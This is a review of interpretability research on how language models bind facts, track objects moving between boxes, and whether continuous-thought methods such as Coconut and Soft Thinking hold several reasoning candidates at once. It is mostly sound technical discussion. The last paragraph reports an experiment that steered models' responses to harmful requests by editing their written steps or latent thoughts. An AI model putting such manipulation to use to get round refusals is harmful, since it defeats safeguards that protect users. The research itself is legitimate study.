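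They used 100 such texts with four statements each and counted only answers that named one of the two objects, so chance is 50%. Two control versions contain the same facts. One gives each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food."). The other puts the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on the main version. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they also did much better when the object came first. These controls show that the models can handle the names, verbs and objects, although the grammar of the main version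 is harder in other ways too.

A model could score 75% without ever storing two facts on one word, so that score would not mean it had mostly solved the task. Suppose it stores only the second fact at each object, which is that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on the two about preparing, which gives it three out of four on average.

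Even a perfect score could come from a model that stored only one fact and worked out the others. Each person prepares one of the two things and consumes the other, so if Bob consumes food, he must prepare drinks, and Alice must prepare food and consume drinks. Adding a third person and a third object would make this shortcut less useful.

Bogdan and Lindsey list three ways a model could store both facts. It could have a single direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares". It could use slots, with "Alice" and "prepares" in one and "Bob" and "consumes" in the other. Or it could divide the facts between neighbouring tokens, one at "food" and one at the full stop, in which case no single token would contain both. They couldn't tell which applies, because the models that succeeded are closed and the open models they could have examined failed.

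Success was therefore limited to the best models of the time. Newer and larger models did better within each family, so later ones may well have less trouble, though this extrapolates from the April 2026 results. Models that reason in writing can avoid the problem more easily, since they often restate the sentence as separate facts before they answer.

### Objects that move between boxes

Alice stays tall throughout her story, but when facts change as a text goes on, a model has to do more than copy them forward. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts about seven boxes. For example, Box 1 contains a peach at first, then someone puts a watch into it and later moves an apple there from Box 0. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

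A model could keep a running list of what is in every box and have the whole list available at the last token. Or it could gather only the information about Box 1, after the question appears. In that case, it might apply the changes to Box 1 one after another in successive layers, or combine them all at once. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the final "the" to distinguish these possibilities. The table shows results for CodeLlama-13B.

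| Hypothesis | What the probes should find at the last token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the model updates all boxes as it reads | The location of every object | Below 30% correct (chance about 12%) |
| H2: the model collects information about one box once the question names it | The contents of that box, but not of the others | Nearly 90% correct for that box (chance about 50%) |
| H3: the model applies the changes to that box in successive layers | The oldest contents most readable in early layers, the final contents in later ones | No such order |
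| H4: the model combines the changes in parallel | Older contents most readable in the same layers as the final ones, but less accurately | This pattern |

In the example, Box 1 starts with a peach, then gains a watch and then an apple. If the model applies these changes in successive layers, a probe for "only the peach" should do best in an early layer, before the model adds the watch. If the model combines the changes in parallel, its state never contains the peach-only list. A probe for that list can still do fairly well, because the peach is also in the final list, but it should do best wherever the final list is most readable. Tang and colleagues found this second pattern regardless of how many changes affected the box, and also in Llama-3.1-70B.

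The accuracies in the table, which count only objects that the text mentions, overstate how well the probes work. Most mentioned objects aren't in the box in question, so a probe can be right most of the time by answering "not there". At the final "the", the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there. At the box numbers in the earlier instructions, accuracy was also high, at 88%, but the probes found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of their reports were correct. This supports the claim that the model collects the contents late, though the probes still make many errors at the final "the".

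CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task. Excluding questions about empty boxes, it answered only 12.6% fully correctly after one change to the box and 2.4% after seven. The researchers compared layers using only questions that the model answered correctly, which is a sensible precaution, but those questions may be unusually easy. Llama-3.1-70B did much better when the prompt included two solved examples, answering 91.3% correctly after one change, but the probes for the location of every object used prompts without examples.

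Tang and colleagues mention earlier work in which toy models fine-tuned to track rearrangements combined the changes layer by layer. They suspect that ordinary language models have less need to do this because the text names every object, so a model can go back and find it.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, came to a similar conclusion by patching. In their texts, three boxes contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of two boxes. Patching the full stop after the instruction affected only the answer about one box. If the model had updated its list as soon as it read the instruction, the full stop should have contained the new arrangement, and patching it should have changed the answers for all the boxes. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box.

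The model therefore seems to leave the rabbit and the sock where they are and redirect its search when the question comes. Oh and Demberg traced this to labels like those of Feng and Steinhardt. In Gemma-2-9B, they changed the label that a small group of attention heads (separate units within the attention components) was looking for. The heads' attention switched to the other box and its object in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. This had little effect in the two Llama models, where changing the labels on the boxes and objects worked better. Each text in the main experiments contained only one swap, so a longer series of changes might require a different method.

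### Several objects in one answer

A box can contain more than one object, so the last token might hold several correct answers. Using texts with one original object and one added later, Tang and colleagues patched in the last token's state from a text with a different arrangement. In the middle layers, this transferred information about the positions of both objects. The model also used much the same directions for the original and added objects.

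That looks like simultaneous representation, but the results are averages, so the token could carry one position in some examples and the other position in others. In a related set of texts, CodeLlama often named all the original objects or all the added ones, and rarely both. Counting how often a single patch transfers both positions would test this.

When an object is removed, the model again stores information that it doesn't use. After an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, probes could read the removal at the word "jar" and, somewhat better, at the box number. Erasing this information at the box number had no effect on the answer, but erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. So the model seems to mark the jar as removed in general, rather than as removed from Box 2.

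This shortcut does no harm in the original texts because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it should fail. When the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3's contents in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark, using the best layer for each model, brought the hat back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. In another test, someone removes an object and then puts it into the box in question. CodeLlama wrongly left the object out in 62% of cases and Llama in 1%.

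## Can a small model hold several search paths in one vector?

A model that reasons in writing has to turn its last hidden state into a single token before each new step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that instead feeds the last hidden state, called a continuous thought, directly back into the model as the next input. Since the model doesn't have to choose a token, this vector could in principle carry several candidates to the next step.

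### How Coconut replaces written steps

Hao and colleagues train the pretrained model GPT-2 on problems with written solutions, such as "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus." The model first trains on the full text. In the next stage, it produces one continuous thought in place of the first sentence and writes the other two. Then it produces two thoughts and writes one sentence, and finally it produces only thoughts, followed by the answer.

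The training loss counts only the text that remains, so a thought has to help the model predict what comes next but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. Replacing the sentences gradually is essential, since a model that went straight to the last stage solved 76.1% of the problems, about as many as a model trained on answers alone (76.7%).

These figures are for ProsQA, the task from which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took their puzzles about wugs and zugs. Each problem lists facts like the ones about Tom and ends with a question such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The facts form a graph in which each person or category is a node and each fact is an edge from one node to another. The average graph has 23 nodes and 36 edges. Exactly one of the two answers can be reached from the person, and the shortest path to it averages 3.8 edges.

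### The claim of breadth-first search

Written reasoning often fails on ProsQA because the model follows one path into a dead end. In one problem, GPT-2 reached a dead end and then generated a statement that was not in the problem, that every yumpus is a rempus. Breadth-first search avoids this by examining all nodes one edge away from the start, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. Hao and colleagues claim that continuous thoughts allow a similar search.

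Their main evidence comes from making the model switch back to words early. In a problem about Alex, who belongs to four categories, the most likely next category was "lempus" after one thought, with a probability of 0.33, and "rorpus" after two, with a probability of 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus, another of Alex's four categories, so the model had not simply continued from lempus. Across the test set, the model usually spread its probability over several candidates after the first thought and over fewer after the second.

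These probabilities come from individual problems, so a mixture across examples can't explain them. But output probabilities spread over several nodes don't show that the thought itself contains several nodes. The model can also attend to the question while it computes the second thought, so it could reach rorpus even if the first thought contained no information about grimpus.

Their own control experiments raise a further doubt. In two of them, the model went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts.

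| Training | ProsQA | School mathematics (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the improvement comes from the training stages rather than the thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) similarly argues that the search pattern doesn't show that Coconut needs its thoughts to solve the task. The thoughts do help with school mathematics, but the evidence for breadth-first search comes from ProsQA.

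### A vector that contains every reachable node

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by choosing a model's weights by hand so that it performs the search. Let R(c) be the set of nodes that can be reached from the start in at most c steps, and u(v) the vector of node v. After c steps, the continuous thought is

t(c) = (sum of u(v) over all nodes v in R(c)) / √(number of nodes in R(c))

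The square root keeps the length of the vector at one. To see how the model computes this, take a graph with six nodes and six facts:

Rex is a wug. Rex is a zug. Every wug is a fen. Every zug is a fen. Every zug is a blicket. Every gorple is a fen. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?

The input represents each fact by two node tokens and an edge marker token. In the first layer, attention copies both nodes into separate parts of the edge marker's vector. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node it contains, and adds the node at the other end. The feed-forward component then sets every weight above a small threshold to one and all others to zero, and the model rescales the result.

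| Step | Rex | Wug | Zug | Fen | Blicket | Gorple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

At the second step, the thought contains Rex, wug and zug, so it attends to every edge except the one that starts at gorple. Two of these edges lead to fen and one to blicket, so attention gives fen twice the weight of blicket, and the feed-forward component then makes the weights equal. To answer, the model takes the last thought and adds the vectors of the two possible answers. Blicket now has twice the weight of every other node, so it scores 0.63 and the others 0.32.

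This construction meets the stronger definition of simultaneous representation, because each node has its own effect. If we delete zug from the vector after step 1, the next vector lacks blicket but still contains fen, because wug also leads there. The model can then no longer choose between blicket and gorple. (A third step would restore blicket, since Rex is still in the vector and leads back to zug.) Deleting wug instead doesn't change the next vector.

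The number of thoughts the model needs grows with the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes. For a graph of n nodes, the best known method with written steps and a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a faster written method exists.

### What a trained model's thoughts contain

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems with solutions of three or four steps, with each node represented by one token. The model solved nearly all of the test problems, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%.

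They then took each thought's inner product with the vector of every node, the same calculation as in a linear probe, and compared four groups of nodes. After n thoughts, a node is "reachable" if it is within n edges of the start and "not reachable" otherwise. "Frontier" nodes are exactly n edges from the start, and "optimal" nodes are the frontier nodes that lead to the answer. The table gives the range of the averages over three training runs.

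| Nodes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.4 to −0.3 | −0.3 to 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 | −0.3 to −0.2 |
| Reachable | 3.6 to 3.7 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Frontier | 5.1 to 5.4 | 2.5 to 2.7 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Optimal | 6.4 to 6.8 | 4.7 to 5.1 | 5.4 to 6.4 | 9.0 to 9.6 |

The model's thoughts clearly distinguish reachable nodes from the rest, but the weights on the reachable nodes are far from equal. The model gives less weight to nodes it reached earlier and the most to nodes on the way to the answer.

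These averages don't show that a single thought contains several nodes. Suppose every graph has two frontier nodes, and every first thought contains only one of them, with an inner product of 10.2 for that node and 0 for the other. If the thought contains the optimal node in 63% of the graphs, the averages will be 6.4 for optimal nodes and 5.1 for the whole frontier, as in the table. The published histograms also don't directly show how many nodes each thought contains, because they pool the nodes of all test graphs by group.

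Two other results make such a mixture unlikely at the first step. A model that committed to the wrong node in 37% of problems and then had to guess would solve only about 82%, unless later thoughts corrected the mistake. Attention is also spread too evenly for such a mixture. When the model computes the first thought, each edge from the start receives an average attention of 2.12, summed over eight heads, with a standard deviation of 1.07. In any graph with two or more such edges, the standard deviation would be at least as large as the average if all the attention went to one edge.

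The first thought probably contains several nodes in individual examples, but the fourth may contain only the optimal one. If four nodes are on the frontier and one is optimal, averages of 2.27 for all four and 9.48 for the optimal node mean that the other three average about −0.1. Counting the frontier nodes in each thought that score above the unreachable ones would show how many each thought contains. To find out whether the trained model uses each node, researchers would also have to delete one node at a time, as in the Rex example.

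### Why training might keep several paths open

During training, the model sees only one correct path per problem, so it is surprising that its thoughts give any weight to other nodes. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at nodes it contains. In their simplified model,

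new weight of v = old weight of v + μ · (sum of the old weights of all nodes with an edge to v)

If μ is zero, the search never gets beyond the first node. If μ is very large, nodes with many incoming edges dominate the prediction. In the Rex graph, fen has two incoming edges from nodes in the first thought, while blicket, the right answer, has only one. At μ = 10, the softmax would give fen 99% of the probability and blicket 0.3%.

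Training to predict the next node on the correct path changes μ at a rate proportional to

d − F(μ)

where d is the number of edges that lead from the current thought to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. For blicket, d is 1. At μ = 0, the formula gives F = 0.79, so μ grows. At μ = 0.89, F reaches 1 and the growth stops, with 21% of the probability on fen and 13% on blicket. Increasing μ further would help blicket against unreachable nodes but would help fen even more.

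The limit on μ exists only if some other node has more incoming edges than the correct one. Otherwise μ grows without bound. The same happens if the training loss rewards any reachable node equally, because favouring fen then doesn't increase the loss.

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on a trained two-layer model. They used the difference between the attention scores of frontier edges and those of other edges as a stand-in for μ. With the usual training, the difference levelled off near 60, and the model solved 96.2% of the test problems. With a loss that rewarded every frontier node, the difference kept growing, as predicted.

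This supports the account of how μ changes, but it is weaker evidence that the limit keeps several paths open. The model whose score kept growing solved 99.0% of the problems, so the task doesn't require a limit. In the simplified model, any positive μ adds every newly reachable node to the vector, and fen always gets twice as much weight as blicket. The limit only keeps the softmax from turning this ratio into near certainty. The measured difference of 60 is also between frontier edges and other edges, but whether several paths stay open depends on the differences among frontier edges.

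The proof also simplifies the model by replacing the softmax in the attention component with a linear function, omitting the second layer's feed-forward component, and assuming that the first layer already copies the nodes correctly. Real training is less reliable. With the same training schedule, reducing the width of the hidden states from 768 to 384 lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 62.0%, and using 12 layers instead of two lowered it to 67.4%. Training the 12-layer model longer with a lower learning rate raised its accuracy to 99.6%.

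### A belief about one answer, or a set of answers?

Because training asks for one next node at a time, the weights in a thought could also express a belief about which node that is. Small models can certainly learn to represent beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained them on sequences from generators with hidden states. (Here, "hidden state" means the unobserved condition of the generator, not a vector in the model.)

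One of their illustrations is a generator that produces a 0, a 1 and a random digit, over and over. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three conditions a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the probability is 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. In general, the observer updates the belief b after a token x by

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

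where T(x) contains the probability of producing x and moving from each condition to each other one. After "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely. The next digit is a coin toss in both cases, so the belief contains information that the prediction doesn't.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to read such beliefs from the vectors of trained models. For one generator with three conditions, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from 64-dimensional vectors, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. For another generator, distances between the model's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But for this generator the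 researchers had to combine all layers, so a single layer may not have contained the whole belief.

A belief differs from simultaneous representation, even though the regression gives every possibility its own probability. The probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for one possibility leaves less for the others, as in a softmax probe. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, several nodes can be fully reachable at once, since Rex is both a wug and a zug.

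A belief, like a softmax, can't distinguish a full set from an empty one. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs as a control, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, where all three probabilities are equal, because the vectors no longer contained any information about the labels.

The trained Coconut model puts growing weight on the optimal node, which could reflect either a belief that becomes more certain or a search that favours promising nodes. Replacing zug with another category inside a thought could help distinguish the two. If the model expands each node separately, the next thought should lose only what follows from zug and gain what follows from the new category.

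### Why large models may differ

Zhu and colleagues' results show that one vector can hold a whole search frontier and that a small model can learn something close to this from training on single solution paths. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Their version of ProsQA uses about 40 different tokens, and the hidden states have 768 dimensions, so every node could have a direction at right angles to all the others. Large models have far more tokens than dimensions, so token directions must overlap. Many names also take up several tokens.

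The small model was also trained only to search graphs, and it received its own vectors as input from the first stage onwards. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on vast amounts of text to predict one token at a time, and Hao and colleagues suspect that this training makes it harder to switch to continuous thoughts. When they applied Coconut to Llama 3-8B, its accuracy in school mathematics was 43.6%, compared with 42.2% when it was trained on answers alone. Even GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, may have had too much of this training, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch.

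## When do language models keep several candidates open in continuous thoughts?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models given mixed vectors without any training for them, pretrained models fine-tuned to reason in vectors, and small models trained from scratch to reason in vectors. They concluded that only the last group shows signs of superposition. An earlier workshop version, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only the first two groups and reported evidence against superposition in both.

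### Feeding in a mixture of tokens

Soft Thinking feeds a weighted mixture of token vectors back into the model and requires no training. In most of the experiments, the mixture contained the 15 most probable tokens.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Soft Thinking on mathematics problems with QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They first compared the entropy of logit lens predictions under Soft Thinking and under ordinary written reasoning. The curves were practically identical, starting high and falling to nearly zero at the last layer. Since the two runs might have produced different text, the researchers then replaced one mixed vector at a time with the vector of its most probable token. This hardly changed QwQ-32B's hidden states, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. In the middle layers, the KL divergence between the logit lens predictions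 with and without the replacement was only about 0.0001.

A model that preserved the mixture perfectly would also produce that result, so it doesn't show that the model discards the alternatives. The mixing weights were already about as one-sided as a 96% to 4% split. If two token vectors have equal length and are at right angles, such a mixture has a cosine of 0.999 with the top token before it enters the first layer.

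In a more informative control, the researchers gave the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens equal weight, which lowers the cosine between the mixture and the top token to 0.58, 0.32 or 0.26 under the same assumptions. The lens predictions in the middle layers of both Qwen models were still close to those for the top token alone, so one-sided weights can't fully explain the similarity.

The equal-weight mixtures did have some effect, though. On the MATH500 benchmark, QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems with written tokens and 94.0% with equal mixtures of three tokens, and it needed about a quarter more reasoning steps with the mixtures. If the model treated each mixture exactly like its top token, neither the accuracy nor the number of steps should change. The extra tokens may act as noise rather than as useful alternatives, but the model doesn't seem to discard them entirely.

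The size of the differences in the middle layers is also hard to judge. The researchers compare them with the divergence from a flat distribution over the whole vocabulary, which is an easy standard to meet. Both runs share all earlier positions, and attention brings their contents into the state, so the predictions might look similar whatever the last input was. Inserting only the second most probable token would show how much the predictions change when the input is a different word.

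With its normal weights, Soft Thinking didn't improve accuracy in these experiments. QwQ-32B solved 96.5% to 96.8% of MATH500 with it. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it solved about 76% with Soft Thinking and 77.3% with written reasoning. Soft Thinking did shorten the reasoning by up to 12%. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also found that the plain version of the method generally does worse than written reasoning.

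### Entropy as a measure of several candidates

To find out what makes models commit to one token, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of its lens predictions fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy of the model with random weights, the entropy stayed near its maximum in every layer. In versions of the model saved during training, the final-layer entropy fell gradually from earlier versions to later ones. The researchers conclude that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to one token.

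The random network is a good control for testing whether training causes the drop. But it also shows that high entropy is not evidence of several candidates, because a network that has learned nothing has the highest entropy.

Low entropy at the last layer is also ambiguous, because a state can contain two candidates even when the next token is almost certain.

Entropy is also hard to interpret when comparing fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned GPT-2 had near-zero entropy at its continuous thoughts in every layer. A two-layer model trained from scratch had higher entropy at its thoughts than a similar model had at its written steps. The researchers take this as a sign of richer representations, but it could equally come from vaguer predictions. Readings of individual entities are better evidence because they show which candidates receive the probability.

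The paper gives conflicting sample sizes for its main entropy curves, 500 problems in the caption and five selected problems in the appendix. This probably doesn't change the result, since measurements on the full datasets, also in the appendix, look similar.

### Fine-tuned models that have the answer before the first thought

For the second case, the researchers used Coconut, which feeds the last hidden state back as the next input. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA's category puzzles, then deleted all the thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

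| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut without its thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest drop is one percentage point. The entity readings from GPT-2 fit this result, since the final answer has the largest share from the first reading onward. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the model finds the answer while it processes the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

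The thoughts may still matter in a few cases. In a separate analysis of 500 test puzzles, GPT-2 solved 17 with its thoughts but not without them. In these 17 puzzles, the final answer had 25% to 35% of the entity probability, and about 70% went to entities that were neither the answer nor directly relevant to the current step. The model seems to have been uncertain rather than searching among the right candidates.

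On the related task ProntoQA, GPT-2 gave the correct answer about 93% of the combined probability of "True" and "False" before the first thought. This share fell to about 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards. The 60% may just be a vague reading, because the lens estimates the next word and no answer is due at that point. The values during the thoughts therefore don't show on their own that the model was considering both answers.

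Aswal and colleagues use a control that could separate such patterns from real reasoning. It resembles Hao and colleagues' pause tokens, but replaces each thought with a learned vector specific to its position. Any pattern that also appears in the control model can't come from information that one thought passes to the next.

### Small models that need their thoughts

For the third case, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch on the simplified version of ProsQA that Zhu and colleagues used, which has only 40 different tokens. At the intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. The pattern was much the same when the model first learned to solve the puzzles in written steps.

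The researchers averaged these shares over many puzzles, rescaled them to count only the entities, and combined the shares of the incorrect neighbours. Rescaling matters less here than in GPT-2, because nodes make up a large part of this model's small vocabulary. The model could still hold one candidate in each puzzle and only appear to hold several on average, although Zhu and colleagues' attention measurements on a similar model make that unlikely for the first thought.

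Deleting the thoughts had a large effect. The main text reports one result for each depth, and the appendix adds averages over three training runs.

| Layers | With thoughts, main text | Without, main text | With thoughts, three runs | Without, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
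| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

The two-layer model clearly depends on its thoughts in all runs, though the drop to 13.8% accuracy without them is larger than usual. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so the model must either name other nodes or systematically prefer the wrong answer. During training, it had to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without thoughts, it may name a node near the start. If so, the drop overstates how much the model needs the thoughts to work out the answer.

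For deeper models, the appendix contradicts the main text's claim that adding layers doesn't lead to shortcuts. Over three runs, deleting the thoughts lowers an eight-layer model's score by only about 15 points. At 12 layers the average drop is 17 points with a standard deviation of 27, so the effect is unclear. In the entity readings, the probability moves from node to node as the thoughts progress in models with two or four layers, but the final answer appears early in models with eight or 12.

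### Width or depth?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also argue that the width of the hidden states matters far more than the number of layers. In one experiment, accuracy fell steadily as they made the models deeper and narrower while keeping the number of parameters at about 15 million. But accuracy averaged over three runs fell almost as much for models that kept their full width of 768.

| Layers | Accuracy when width shrinks to keep the size constant | Accuracy when width stays at 768 |
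|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% (width 768) | 96.0% |
| 4 | 91.8% (width 544) | 96.9% |
| 8 | 81.6% (width 384) | 83.4% |
| 12 | 72.4% (width 320) | 71.7% |

At 8 and 12 layers, cutting the width by half or more makes almost no difference, so most of the decline comes from the added depth. The effect of depth may itself reflect difficult training rather than a limit of deep models, since Zhu and colleagues fixed the same problem by training longer with a lower learning rate.

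A second experiment supports the claim about width better because it varies width while keeping depth fixed. With two layers, accuracy rose from 64.9% at a width of 64 to 75.4% at 256 and 96.7% at 768. Deleting the thoughts lowered accuracy by less than three points at a width of 64 but by 48 points at 256. Adding layers to the narrow models helped little, and the best model with a width of 64 or less reached 68.3%.

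Shallow models need a certain width before they learn to use their continuous thoughts. This could be because the vector must be wide enough to hold several candidates. The graphs are about 28 nodes wide, and the theoretical minimum model width grows in proportion to graph width. However, a narrow model may also fail at other parts of the task, such as copying the facts correctly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

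### Why fine-tuned models take the shortcut

The fine-tuned models and those trained from scratch differ in several ways besides pretraining. GPT-2 has 12 layers, while the clearest signs of several candidates come from models with two or four. GPT-2 solves most ProsQA puzzles without any thoughts, so 12 layers are evidently enough to solve them in a single pass. A two-layer model has to spread the same search over several passes. Depth may therefore explain part of the difference, especially since deep models trained from scratch also show the answer early.

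The training target also differs. The usual Coconut procedure trains the thoughts to help the model predict all the remaining text, including the final answer, which rewards working out the answer immediately. In the version for small models, the target after each thought is only the next node.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tested a change of this kind. In the early training stages, it limited the target to the next step, and in later stages it kept reusing data from earlier ones. With both changes, adding noise to the thoughts reduced accuracy on ProsQA to about 4%, so the model's output depended on them. This is again far below 50%, which suggests that the noise disrupts the output altogether. The experiment shows that the shortcut depends on the training method, but not that the thoughts contain several candidates after these changes.

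The shortcut also seems to develop during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models through training and measured how responsive their answers were on 405 pairs of ProsQA problems. During Coconut's second and third stages, accuracy rose while responsiveness fell by 42.3 percentage points. Two more training runs showed the same fall at the start of the third stage. Examining only the finished model would therefore miss the period when its thoughts mattered more.

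The same study found no such period for CODI, the other widely studied method. CODI uses six continuous thoughts from the start of training instead of introducing them in stages. It trains the model to answer correctly and to match the hidden state, at a key token, of a version that writes out its steps. CODI's responsiveness on ProsQA was close to zero early in training and only 3.8% at the best checkpoint, compared with 0.3% for a model without reasoning steps.

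### Arithmetic depends more on the thoughts

Whether a model uses its thoughts also depends on the task. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut and CODI, then stopped the reasoning after zero to five thoughts. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with their full reasoning. Models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers stopped changing. On school mathematics, the Coconut and CODI models needed at least some of their thoughts.

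The study then trained each model to answer immediately, after written steps or after continuous thoughts, so all three modes had the same training data. On the two logic tasks, thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with answering immediately. On school mathematics, thoughts raised accuracy by at most 5.9 points, for GPT-2 with CODI, and written steps beat thoughts in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Much of the advantage of continuous reasoning on the logic tasks therefore seems to come from training on worked solutions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly argues that in chess the benefit comes from the trained weights rather than the thoughts.

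In the arithmetic problems, the logit lens often shows intermediate results one after another. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, 30 ranked first at one thought, 40 ranked first three thoughts later, and 70 ranked first at the end. The representation is sequential, and the numbers are parts of one solution rather than alternative answers.

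To test how common this is, the study searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought for a complete correct solution. It found one in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, if numbers from the question also counted as available. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five attempts per problem. The search doesn't show that the model uses these numbers, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

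Problems in the dataset have a median of five valid solutions. Before numbers from the question were allowed, accepting any valid solution instead of only the original one raised the search's success rate for GPT-2 with Coconut from 54% to 65%. But the search stops at one solution, so it doesn't show whether a model encodes two at once.

For 24% to 36% of wrong answers, a correct solution was still readable, although a wrong one was stronger. This comes closer to showing two alternatives in a single run. But the two solutions could share most of their numbers or be in different thoughts, so it isn't evidence that one vector contains both.

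### Replacing one question's thoughts with another's

If continuous thoughts contain candidates for one question, replacing them with thoughts from another question should usually change the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by swapping either the written steps or the continuous thoughts between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

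| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after the exchange | Accuracy with thoughts, before and after | Answers changed, written steps | Answers changed, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

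The thoughts evidently contain little that these models need to answer the questions. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, so the models had never been trained to put useful information about MMLU questions into their thoughts. The exchange also changes up to 23% of the answers, so the vectors do have some effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models' responses to harmful requests. With LLaMA 3 8B, they succeeded in 50% of cases by changing the written steps and in 5% by changing the continuous thoughts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. A written explanation usually has many more tokens than the five continuous thoughts, so the comparison partly reflects how much of the input the researchers could change.

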